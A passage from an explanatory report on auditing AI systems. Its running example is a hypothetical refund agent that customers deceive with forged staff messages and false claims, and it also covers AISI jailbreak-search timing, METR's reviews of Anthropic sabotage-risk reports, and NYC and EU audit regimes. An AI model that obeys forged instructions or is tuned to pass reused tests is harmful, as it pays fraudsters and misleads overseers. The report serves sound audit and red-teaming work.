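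These figures come from the exact method of Clopper and Pearson. The formula in most textbooks, the Wald interval, is the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, and it works badly for rare events. With no wrong payments, the standard error is zero, so the interval contains only zero, which would mean that the agent can never be fooled. With three in 500, the interval runs from slightly below zero to about 1.3%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calls the Wald interval erratic at very high or low rates, particularly in small samples, and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For the auditor's 21 wrong payments, Wilson's method gives 2.8% to 6.3%, so the verdict is the same as with the exact method.

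Many published evaluations give no confidence interval. Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

Evaluators can also calculate the wrong interval. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the wider population is larger because it includes uncertainty from the choice of questions. When NIST compared 22 language models, some pairs differed significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. The refund company's claim concerns all misleading requests of the stated kinds, so the auditor needs the interval for the wider population.

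Running the same 500 cases again shows how consistent the agent is, though auditors still need new cases. If the agent accepts a particular lie one time in five, one run has a 20% chance of catching the problem, and five runs have about a 67% chance.

#### Where the wrong payments came from

An overall rate can hide large differences between kinds of deception. Suppose the company's set contained only false delivery reports, and the auditor's results looked like this:

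| Kind of deception | Requests | Wrong payments | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False delivery reports | 250 | 2 | 0.8% | 0.1% to 2.9% |
| Invented promises | 150 | 4 | 2.7% | 0.7% to 6.7% |
| Forged staff messages | 100 | 15 | 15% | 9% to 24% |

Forged staff messages are clearly the main problem, and the company never tested them. There is much less evidence that engineers tuned the agent to the old cases. The agent made no wrong payments on the company's 500 false delivery reports and two on the auditor's 250. If it were equally likely to fail on any of these 750 requests, both failures would be among the auditor's cases about 11% of the time.

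The breakdown also lets the auditor estimate how the overall rate would change if customers behaved differently. In this test, forged messages make up 20% of requests. If they made up 40% and the agent stayed the same, the overall rate would rise from 4.2% to about 6.9%.

### Repeated attempts and attackers who adapt

A dishonest customer can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 4.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one wrong payment in ten attempts is

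> 1 − 0.958¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

With the ends of the interval in place of 4.2%, the answer ranges from about 23% to 48%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the agent always refuses one story and always believes another, repeating the refused story gains nothing, but switching stories may work immediately. An attacker who learns from each refusal will usually do better than the formula's estimate. If the company limited each customer to three attempts, the chance would fall to about 12%, again assuming independent attempts. However, people can get around the limit by opening new accounts.

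The bounds on the failure rate apply to requests drawn at random, so they do not cover an attacker who adapts and chooses the requests most likely to work. Suppose one unusual story fools the agent every time, but only one in 10,000 misleading requests contains it. A random test of 500 misleading requests has about a 5% chance of including the story. An attacker who discovers it can use it in every request and share it with others, and the failure rate on those requests is 100%.

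More random cases won't solve this problem. The auditor can hire people to attack the agent, and then report how much effort they spent and what they achieved. A useful entry in the report might read:

> Two testers with experience of refund fraud sent the agent 2,400 messages in 60 hours of testing. They knew the published policy but not the agent's instructions. They obtained the first wrong payment after seven hours, and the same approach then worked in 18 of 20 further attempts.

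At a payment limit of $200, those 18 payments could be worth up to $3,600, easily enough to justify seven hours of a thief's time. Few people would bother if the approach worked only once.

Measuring the effort an attack takes can also show progress that a pass-or-fail test would miss. AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways around a model's safety rules. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government reports that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Every system they tested remained vulnerable, so both generations would have failed a test that required no successful attacks.

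Estimates of the effort needed to break a system depend heavily on the testers, and attackers who use AI can make many more attempts in an hour than a person working without it. The auditor should therefore describe the team's skills, tools and knowledge of the system, and should not report an unsuccessful search as a percentage.

### Recording what nobody tested

At the end, the auditor should list the conditions that the test left out and state whether each was omitted because of the scope of the claim, a lack of time or a refusal by the company. For the refund agent, the list might include languages other than English, attackers who know the agent's instructions, and an outage at the payment provider. A reader who runs a shop with mostly Spanish-speaking customers can then see that the 4.2% may not apply there.

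An audit needs a separate entry for suppliers. If the company rents its language model and the vendor will not explain how it tests updates, the auditor can test the current model but cannot predict how the next version will perform. Owotogbe and colleagues added a requirement to their list after two practitioners in their survey raised this kind of problem. Auditors must identify the outside components a system depends on, assess how a failure or change in them could affect it, and state how limited access restricts the conclusion.

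### How settled these methods are

The statistical methods are old, but evaluators have not agreed on how to apply them to AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on draft guidance and acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover tests of AI agents or of attacks on safeguards, and an auditor of the refund agent needs both. It explains that agents raise further questions, such as how to configure the closed test environment.

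Owotogbe and colleagues have made the broadest attempt to set out what a robustness audit should include. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements from them. These include defining the claim and its exclusions, checking the quality of the test data, confirming failures across different parts of the system, and reassessing after important changes. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement, and about 81% of the ratings were in agreement. A requirement on suppliers brought the final total to 44.

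No requirement met the researchers' threshold for "challenged". The least popular, with 72% agreement, was to vary stakeholders' involvement according to the risk they face. Training-time measures to make a model more robust were next, with 73%. One respondent objected to "a conflation of auditing with engineering", and under the final wording auditors only have to assess whether such measures work. Others disputed whether every audit needs dashboards or checks built into the company's development software. Several wanted lighter requirements for low-risk systems, which seems sensible for a shop whose agent can pay out at most $20.

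The high agreement is limited evidence. Few people would object to checking data quality, and only 42 of the 128 respondents reported having taken part in robustness auditing or assessment. About 40% had less than a year's experience in the area. Only 8% of the people invited replied, so respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject.

Nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits. The requirements also leave the choice of tests and pass marks to the auditor. Owotogbe and colleagues propose having several auditors assess the same system, with and without the requirements, and comparing the tests they choose and their conclusions.

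## Comparing the records with the test results and giving an opinion

In the refund audit, all 59 sampled changes passed the company's test before release, yet the agent wrongly paid 21 of 500 new misleading requests, about four times the rate the company claims. These results can both be true because the company's test contains only false delivery reports, while 15 of the 21 wrong payments followed forged staff messages.

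### Finding the cause

Forged messages may not explain the whole difference. Without them, the agent wrongly paid six of 400 requests, or 1.5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 3.2%. Because that interval includes the 1% limit, the result doesn't show whether the agent would meet the limit on the other two kinds of deception. The auditor should therefore check several possible causes of the difference.

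The audit criteria may require only a process, so the auditor checks whether the 4.2% violates any of them. The company's release rule requires each version to pass the 500 cases but doesn't require those cases to resemble what customers try. This gap is the main cause here, and it means the agent could pay every forger without anyone breaking the rule.

A vague claim can also hide a failure. The usual sign is that people start arguing about what the claim means after the result comes in. In its file, the company promises a limit for "misleading requests" but doesn't define them. If the auditor had not agreed on three kinds of deception beforehand, the company could now argue that a forged message is hacking and doesn't count. That would leave six wrong payments in 400, too few to refute the claim.

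If engineers have tuned the agent to a reused test set, it will do much better on the old cases than on new ones of the same kind. Here the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The auditor can also read the change history for fixes that address only one stored case, such as an instruction to refuse refunds for one brand of kettle.

Customers may be using a different version from the one that passed, and auditors can check for this by comparing hashes or answers. If the versions differ, the 180 records may be genuine but describe agents that no customer ever used.

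The company may have tested the model without the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that safe components do not necessarily make a safe system, and add that strong controls can keep a worrying model low-risk. The auditor can resend the 15 successful forged messages through both the live system and the company's test setup. The live system needs retesting too because the agent's answers vary, and some of the 15 might fail the second time anyway. If the live system pays 14 of them and the test setup pays two, the live agent is probably relying on something the setup leaves out, such as the notes field in the order record.

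Old results can also go out of date because the agent or its attackers have changed. To help tell which, the auditor can run the fresh requests on a stored version of the agent from last January. If the January version does much better, a later change weakened the agent. If it does just as badly, the agent already had the weakness in January, and the company's test didn't cover it. This may be impossible if the company rents its model and the vendor has withdrawn the old one.

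### The four combinations

| Process followed? | Fresh test | What the results support | What the auditor does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Passed | Both statements, for the tested version and conditions | Checks how closely the required test resembles the fresh one, to judge whether later versions are likely to pass |
| Yes | Failed | The statement about the process, but not the one about robustness | Looks for the cause and reports both results together |
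| No | Passed | The robustness claim, for the tested version only | Finds out what staff skipped and why, and recommends an early retest |
| No | Failed | Neither statement | Warns the board at once, and runs the skipped tests on stored versions to see whether they would have caught the fault |

An inconclusive test fits none of these rows. The auditor should collect more cases or report that the evidence does not settle the claim.

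Skipped tests matter for the next version even if the current agent passes, though the company will probably argue that they didn't matter. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of making the agent easy to cheat. The refund company makes 50 changes in just over three months, which gives about a 39% chance that at least one of them has done so. A gate that stops four out of five bad changes would cut this to about 10%.

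METR (2026) gave a similarly divided verdict on part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The evidence included a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed on this evidence alone, but other evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field. A refund auditor can likewise report that the agent passed but that the company had poor grounds for expecting it to, although METR was criticising an argument rather than a skipped control.

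METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), a separate assessment of the same model, treated weeks of public use without a major incident as evidence in the model's favour. Such evidence is much weaker for the refund agent, because customers who get money by lying have no reason to complain.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have standard ways to express how sure they are of their conclusions. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets rules for assurance on subjects other than past financial accounts. Other professionals may use the standard if they follow equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control.

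For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states the conclusion positively:

> In our opinion, the company tested its changes before release, in all material respects.

For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and states only whether anything suggested a material error:

> Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company failed, in any material respect, to test its changes before release.

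A limited assurance opinion can sound almost as good as a reasonable assurance opinion but is based on much less evidence. An auditor might look at ten changes instead of 59 and rely more on interviews. If 12 of the 180 changes were untested, a random sample of ten would miss all of them about half the time. The IAASB therefore requires a limited assurance report to state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than in a reasonable assurance engagement. It sets no percentage for either level, so the auditor chose the 95% confidence level in the refund audit.

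Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1, the lowest of their four levels for AI developers, "limited assurance". They concede that some standards in other fields would not count such work as an audit.

One report can combine reasonable and limited assurance, because the IAASB allows a separate conclusion on each aspect of the subject. *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (IAASB, 2025) includes an example. A refund auditor could give reasonable assurance about the release gate and limited assurance about staff training. Limited assurance about robustness needs more caution, because a small test can easily miss rare failures. An agent with a 3% failure rate would have about a 22% chance of handling 50 misleading requests without a wrong payment.

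### Which errors are material

An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's intended readers. For example, if the agent receives 20,000 misleading requests a year and the average wrong payment is $60, wrongly paying 1% of them costs $12,000 and wrongly paying 4.2% costs $50,400. An insurer would probably charge more at the higher rate, so the error is material to the insurer. A retailer that loses millions to shoplifting might not care.

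Materiality does not depend on the level of assurance, because readers need the same information either way. Under IAASB guidance, auditors may consider an error's size and also whether it was deliberate, breaks a law or crosses a stated threshold. Small errors can be material when added together. A result just inside a limit may also call for more work, as in the IAASB's example of an auditor who finds a 9% error rate where the criteria allow 10%.

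Once the auditor has decided which errors are material, there are four possible conclusions:

| Conclusion | When the auditor gives it | Example from a refund audit |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The auditor has enough evidence and finds no material error | Staff tested every sampled change before release |
| Qualified | A material problem affects only part of the subject | The company followed its rule "except for" two weeks when the gate was off |
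| Adverse | Material errors are so widespread or fundamental that an exception would not be enough | The agent wrongly pays 4.2% of misleading requests against a limit of 1% |
| Disclaimer | The auditor cannot get enough evidence, and the gap could affect the whole conclusion | The company deleted its test log |

The results do not support a qualified conclusion that the refund company's agent meets the limit "except for" forged messages, though the company might ask for one. On the other two kinds of deception, the upper end of the interval is about 3.2%, so the auditor cannot state that the agent meets the limit for those either. An adverse conclusion on the robustness claim is more accurate.

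The IAASB's rules also allow the auditor to give an unmodified conclusion if the company's own statement properly describes the failure and the contract requires a conclusion about that statement. The auditor must then add a paragraph drawing attention to the failure. A company that publishes "our agent failed its 1% limit, with a measured rate of 4.2%" could therefore get an unmodified conclusion. That conclusion would be correct, but a reader who saw only the word "unmodified" would probably misunderstand it.

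### When one failed control outweighs fifty that worked

Auditors under the Illinois Act will need similar judgment to decide whether a developer "substantially complied". A developer might have 51 controls, of which 50 worked all year. The last one required outside experts to attack a model's safeguards before release, but staff released a dangerous model without asking anyone to do it.

The developer complied with 98% of its controls if each control counts equally. Counting has some advantages, since two auditors would reach the same number and "substantially" has to allow for some failures. But it treats the missing attack as no more important than a missing training certificate.

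The IAASB discusses an organisation that complies with nine legal provisions and breaches a tenth. It suggests considering how significant the breached provision is and how it relates to the others. For example, if three of the developer's 50 working controls covered choosing the experts, approving their budget and filing their report, they were useless for this release because the attack never took place.

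Weighing controls by their significance also fits the Illinois Act better, because the auditor must describe material deviations, not just count them. The Illinois General Assembly listed substantial compliance and material deviations as separate items in the report, so it apparently expected some developers to have both. One material deviation therefore need not rule out substantial compliance, but it should if the failed control was the only effective barrier between a dangerous model and the public.

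If an outside test is missing, the auditor can ask whether another control served the same purpose. The gap would be less serious if an internal team had attacked the safeguards just as hard. Before fieldwork begins, the auditor should list the controls whose failure alone would normally prevent a finding of substantial compliance. Otherwise the developer can argue after every failure that the control was never important.

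### A model opinion for the refund agent

The refund auditor should give a separate conclusion on each of the company's statements. A short version might read:

> As independent auditors, we report to the company's directors on two statements by the company. The first is that every change to its refund agent from 1 January to 31 December passed the 500-case test before release. The second is that the agent wrongly pays at most 1% of misleading requests, as the annex defines them. We planned our work to give reasonable assurance on both. In our opinion, the company tested its changes before release, in all material respects. We examined a random sample of 59 of the 180 changes, plus every change to the agent's model, tools or payment limit, and found no deviations. With 95% confidence, at most seven of the 180 changes went live untested. In our opinion, the agent does not meet the 1% limit.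 From 12 to 23 January, version 180 wrongly paid 21 of 500 new misleading requests (4.2%, with a 95% interval of 2.6% to 6.4%). Fifteen of these payments followed forged staff messages. The company's 500-case test contains no such messages, so our conclusion about testing is not evidence that the agent resists them. We extracted the release and payment logs ourselves, interviewed six employees and sent requests from customer accounts. We read the agent's instructions but had no access to the weights of the rented model. We did not test languages other than English, attackers who know the agent's instructions, the version that support staff use, or how often the agent refuses honest customers. Our conclusion about testing covers only the stated year, and our conclusion about the 1% limit covers only version 180. A later version would have to pass an independent test with new requests before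 anyone could describe it as meeting the limit.

The full report would also name the standard the auditor followed and carry a date and signature. If the auditor hired fraud specialists to write or run the test, the report may mention them, but not in a way that reduces the auditor's responsibility for the conclusion. The IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on using outside experts, and the changes apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

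A company could still quote the process conclusion in an advertisement and leave out the other one. The contract can prevent this by requiring anyone who quotes either conclusion to include both.

### Disputes over findings

Before the auditor signs, the company should have a chance to correct factual errors and supply missing evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend allowing this at defined points, recording the company's objections, and including them in the final audit record where appropriate. Remaining disagreements should go to a process such as arbitration without delaying the rest of the audit.

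The refund company might object that some of the test requests were unrealistic or that the agent decided them correctly. The auditor can calculate how many of these objections would have to succeed to change the conclusion. To bring 1% back inside the 95% interval, the company would have to overturn 11 of the 21 wrong payments. If it contests only three, 1% would stay outside the interval even if all three objections succeeded, so there is little reason to delay the report.

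The company might instead raise its limit to 5% after seeing the result, but the true rate could still exceed that limit because the interval extends to 6.4%. Readers should also be able to see the original claim. When Anthropic prepared changes to its February report in response to METR's criticism, METR reviewed the anticipated version but also published its original review, which it recommended readers use.

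METR also grades its disagreements by whether they could change the main conclusion, and marks those resolved through private correspondence. In its sabotage review, METR first raised a significant issue about what Anthropic's training tasks rewarded. After Anthropic supplied further results from an automated scan of the tasks, METR downgraded the issue to minor. METR also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that Anthropic had done a basic human review of these. Readers can therefore see that private evidence affected the review, although they cannot check that evidence themselves.

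A company and its reviewers don't have to agree before they publish. Anthropic released its pilot sabotage report in 2025 with METR's review, although it did not accept every concern. It believed that more discussion could have resolved some disagreements, but preferred to publish rather than wait for consensus.

The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. Developers therefore have a reason to contest words such as "material" even when they accept the facts. Auditors, in turn, have a reason to state facts and judgments in separate sentences, so that a dispute over one does not obscure the other.

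### Redacting the report

The refund company has a good reason to hide the exact wording of the forged messages, because other customers could copy it, but no comparable reason to hide that the messages worked 15 times in 100. It also shouldn't remove the version, the dates or the exclusions, since readers need them to know what the result covers.

The distinction is often less clear at AI developers. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, to protect trade secrets, although both companies have publicly supported editorial independence. One source said that valuable intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

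An auditor who has read the full report can at least tell other readers whether the redactions matter. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, it considered the scope of the redactions, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements. METR accepted all five redactions. However, it noted that one passage labelled as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little downside.

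Such a review can be very short. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR stated in one sentence that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. The Illinois Act requires developers to describe and justify their redactions. It does not require the auditor to comment on them, but an auditor could add a sentence like METR's.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. This statement matters because a company can mislead readers without redacting anything if its summary leaves out an adverse conclusion.

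### Checking that repairs worked

After an adverse report, the company might add a filter that blocks forged staff messages. The auditor can quickly resend the 21 requests that fooled the agent, but this shows only whether the company fixed those examples. A proper retest uses the 500 requests that the auditor kept secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding canary data to the test, which are unusual strings that would reveal whether somebody had trained the model on it. The auditor can also search the agent's instructions for these strings, in case an engineer pasted in some of the cases.

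If the repaired agent wrongly pays four of the 500 new requests, the filter has almost certainly helped. But the 95% interval for the rate of wrong payments runs from about 0.2% to 2.0%, so the company still has not shown that it meets the 1% limit. Showing that would take a larger test.

The auditor should also check whether the filter blocks honest customers who forward genuine messages from staff. Future changes could weaken the filter without anyone noticing, so the company should also add forged messages to the release test and replace some of them regularly. The auditor can then check that it has done so.

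### When an opinion should expire

The process conclusion describes a past year, so later changes to the agent do not make it false, although it gradually becomes less useful. A favourable robustness conclusion can suddenly become unreliable, so the auditor should list the events after which readers should no longer rely on it.

| Event | Example | What the auditor needs to repeat |
|---|---|---|
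| New model | The vendor replaces the language model | The whole robustness test |
| New tool or power | The agent can now issue store credit, or its payment limit rises | Tests of how customers could abuse the new power, and a smaller repeat of the rest |
| New use | The company starts selling in Brazil | Tests with requests from the new customers |
| New attack | A fraud forum publishes a message that fools similar agents | Tests of that attack and its variations, as soon as possible |

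Unlike the other events, a new attack can make the opinion unreliable even if the company has changed nothing. Events elsewhere can also make an assessment of an AI developer unreliable. Anthropic's sabotage report listed assumptions that had to remain true for its assessment to cover future models. METR wanted to add the assumption that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale in a way that gives the model more opportunities for sabotage than it has at Anthropic.

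A company that makes 180 changes a year cannot repeat a full audit after each one. Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Governance might need a review every six or twelve months, a new release or an incident would trigger a separate review, and software would monitor the configuration continuously. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger recertification.

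For the refund agent, a small monthly check could cover the period between full tests. If the filter stopped working and forged messages again succeeded 15% of the time, a check with 30 new forged messages would detect the problem with about 99% probability. The same check would miss a rise in the success rate to 2% more than half the time, so a fixed expiry date is also useful. One possible interval is a quarter, the interval used for tests in AIUC-1.

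Somebody also has to tell the auditor about these events. Under the IAASB's standard, auditors must respond appropriately if they learn of facts that might have changed their report, but they have no duty to keep checking after they sign. The contract should require the company to tell the auditor about planned changes and report new attacks promptly, and should let the auditor withdraw the opinion if the company fails to do so.

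An adverse conclusion needs a different rule. It should stay on record, with the system version and date, and the refund company should have to disclose it until a later version passes an independent test. If it lapsed with every new model or tool, the company could remove it with a trivial change.

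## What past audits found and what they missed

New York City and the European Union require outside audits of some automated systems, and the results are public. Few of the auditors tested robustness the way the refund auditor does. But researchers and government officials have rechecked some of their work, so these cases show what a finished audit can get wrong or leave out.

### Hiring tools in New York City

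New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It applies to employers who use software to help decide whom to hire or promote in the city. Every year, these employers must have an independent auditor examine the tool for bias by race and sex, and they must post a summary of the audit online. They must also tell candidates that they use the tool.

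The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

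For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. A tool needs an audit only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human decisions. Two employers can therefore use the same product when only one may need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool needs an audit and doesn't have to publish the decision. A job seeker who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance".

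They also identify a reason for employers not to publish their audit results. A bad ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, and losing that lawsuit could cost much more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results.

#### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) had collected 116 audits by November 2024, all they could find. About 53% of these audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In the smaller collection from the 2024 study, 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.8. The two figures are compatible because one audit contains many ratios.

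Some of the ratios are poor evidence about the tool. Most reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used "test data", which the law allows when there are too few real records. Some auditors produced this data by giving invented applicants random scores, which makes all groups look roughly equal however biased the tool is.

Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left those applicants out of the ratios. Suppose the tool selected 50% of the most selected group and 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to another group. The second group's ratio is 45% divided by 50%, or 0.9. If the tool also rejected 50 applicants of unknown race who belonged to that group, the group's selection rate would be 45/150, or 30%, and its ratio 0.6.

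Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst case to every audit that disclosed how many applicants were missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, though they consider the worst case unlikely. If the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure would fall to 28%.

The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers and kinds of job, which can hide discrimination completely. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white and 30% of Black applicants for engineering jobs, and the reverse for sales jobs. If all four groups of applicants are the same size, the pooled selection rate is 40% for both races, and the impact ratio is 1. For engineering alone it is 0.6. A Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role (reported in Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean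 it's fair*).

Pooling may also explain why several employers published audits with identical figures. Near-identical reports were also central to the Delve allegations, but the researchers couldn't establish why these employers' figures matched, and the law permits employers to share an audit.

Some companies claimed far more than their audits supported. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group.

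#### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could consult the city's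 technology office, but used neither.

The department mostly waited for complaints. The state auditors tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 hotline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. In one call, the hotline told the caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation. A small number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

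Even the state's review of the 32 companies could not measure compliance across the city, because the department had taken the companies from lists of employers that had published audits. The 2024 researchers had found no audit at 373 of their 391 employers, and a sample of published audits cannot show how many employers without an audit should have had one.

The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors had identified, so it remains unclear how many were real. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

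The department has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, more staff and a division for research and analytics, and lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. The city council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect employees. These changes make better enforcement more likely, but they do not show that more employers now comply.

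### Large online platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks whether each company meets duties such as handling reports of illegal content, disclosing who paid for advertisements and reducing systemic risks, for example to elections or public health. Many of these risks depend on recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. The company must respond to the auditor's recommendations in an audit implementation report, according to the European Commission.

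The auditor grades compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a company can fail even if it meets nearly all its duties. Compact's *From regulation to reality* covers the first round of audits, and its *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* covers the second, with percentages from KPMG (2026).

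| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' services in scope | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 18 | 19 |
| Other results | Wikipedia avoided a negative opinion | Stripchat received a positive opinion and Snapchat a positive one with comments; the reports for Temu and XNXX did not appear with the others |
| Positive conclusions on individual duties | 72% | 79% |
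| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The numbers do not establish that the platforms improved, although KPMG, which audits some of them, describes the change as a steady improvement. The three percentages add up to 100% in each round, so they apparently exclude duties on which the auditor gave no conclusion. If auditors reached 100 conclusions, 11 of them negative, and the next year gave no conclusion on five of those 11 duties, the negative share would fall from 11% to about 6% without any change at the platforms. The later round also added four platforms, which makes the two rounds hard to compare.

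In the third round, which covers 2025–2026, auditors also have to check the commitments of companies that signed the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, and can use new guidelines on protecting minors as a benchmark.

#### How far the auditors tested algorithms

The Commission set rules for these audits in Delegated Regulation 2024/436. Auditors must state the criteria they apply and use analytical procedures that cover algorithmic systems. If other evidence leaves them with "reasonable doubts", they must also run tests, including tests of algorithms. The AI Act sets a similar condition for notified bodies.

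*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) examined most of the first-round reports and found little ambitious testing. For example, EY submitted or inspected a notice about illegal content on Facebook and confirmed that an automatic receipt followed. This tested one function, but the report does not show whether EY tried different screens, accounts or kinds of notice. For YouTube, EY compared the recommender systems' documentation and code with the company's public description of them. That comparison can reveal a false description, but it cannot show what the systems recommend to a teenager after a week of use.

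EY also wrote that it gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems" at YouTube. KPMG used similar language for TikTok, and Deloitte for LinkedIn. EY's reason was that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may contain biases. Holznagel objects that this is a reason to examine them more closely. Auditors can reasonably refuse to guarantee how an algorithm will behave, but they could report what it did in a defined test, as the refund auditor does.

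The auditors treated deliberate manipulation of the platforms similarly. EY read YouTube's risk assessment and concluded that the company had appropriately considered how people might manipulate the service, but EY does not appear to have attempted any manipulation itself. Its conclusion is therefore evidence about YouTube's planning, and only weak evidence that the service resists an organised campaign.

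The companies often supplied the audit criteria. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not interpret the law, so for vague terms such as "promptly", EY used Meta's definition where one existed. Facebook considered 72 hours "timely" for decisions on complaints. Disclosing these definitions is useful to regulators, but an auditor who accepts all of them checks only whether the company followed its own reading of the law.

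#### X and its two auditors

In the first round, auditors gave no conclusion on some duties because the Commission was investigating the company. EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. An industry group that includes both firms had advised this approach because the Commission might have important evidence that the auditor had not seen. Holznagel finds no basis for the approach in the DSA. The argument is also weak, because auditors rarely see all the evidence and can limit their conclusions to what they examined.

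Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that FTI Consulting, which audited X, was the only auditor in the first round of DSA audits to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, advertising and content moderation contributed to those risks. X told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but did not produce that assessment.

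X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X hired BDO, a member of the same industry group, for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

Switching auditors does not by itself prove that X wanted a gentler audit, because the DSA allows it and other EU laws require it of some companies. But the switch meant that the newer report contains no conclusion on the duties FTI had found X to be breaching, and someone who reads only that report would learn nothing about the earlier findings.

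In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for shortcomings in advertising transparency and for misleading users with its verification badges. This was the first fine under the DSA. It did not concern systemic risk, so it is not evidence for or against FTI's negative conclusions on systemic risk.

Even FTI's critical work was mostly about procedure. Albert warns that stricter document checks may still lead platforms to improve their paperwork more than their services. So none of the percentages in the table measures how well a recommender system resists manipulation.

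### How developers respond to findings about frontier models

Outside evaluators test frontier models but usually can't make the developer fix anything. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examines what happened after evaluators reported a problem. Its lead author, Stephen Casper, also led the 2024 work on black-box access.

The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed the findings in four steps:

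1. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
2. Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could be a safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.
3. Of the 211, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.
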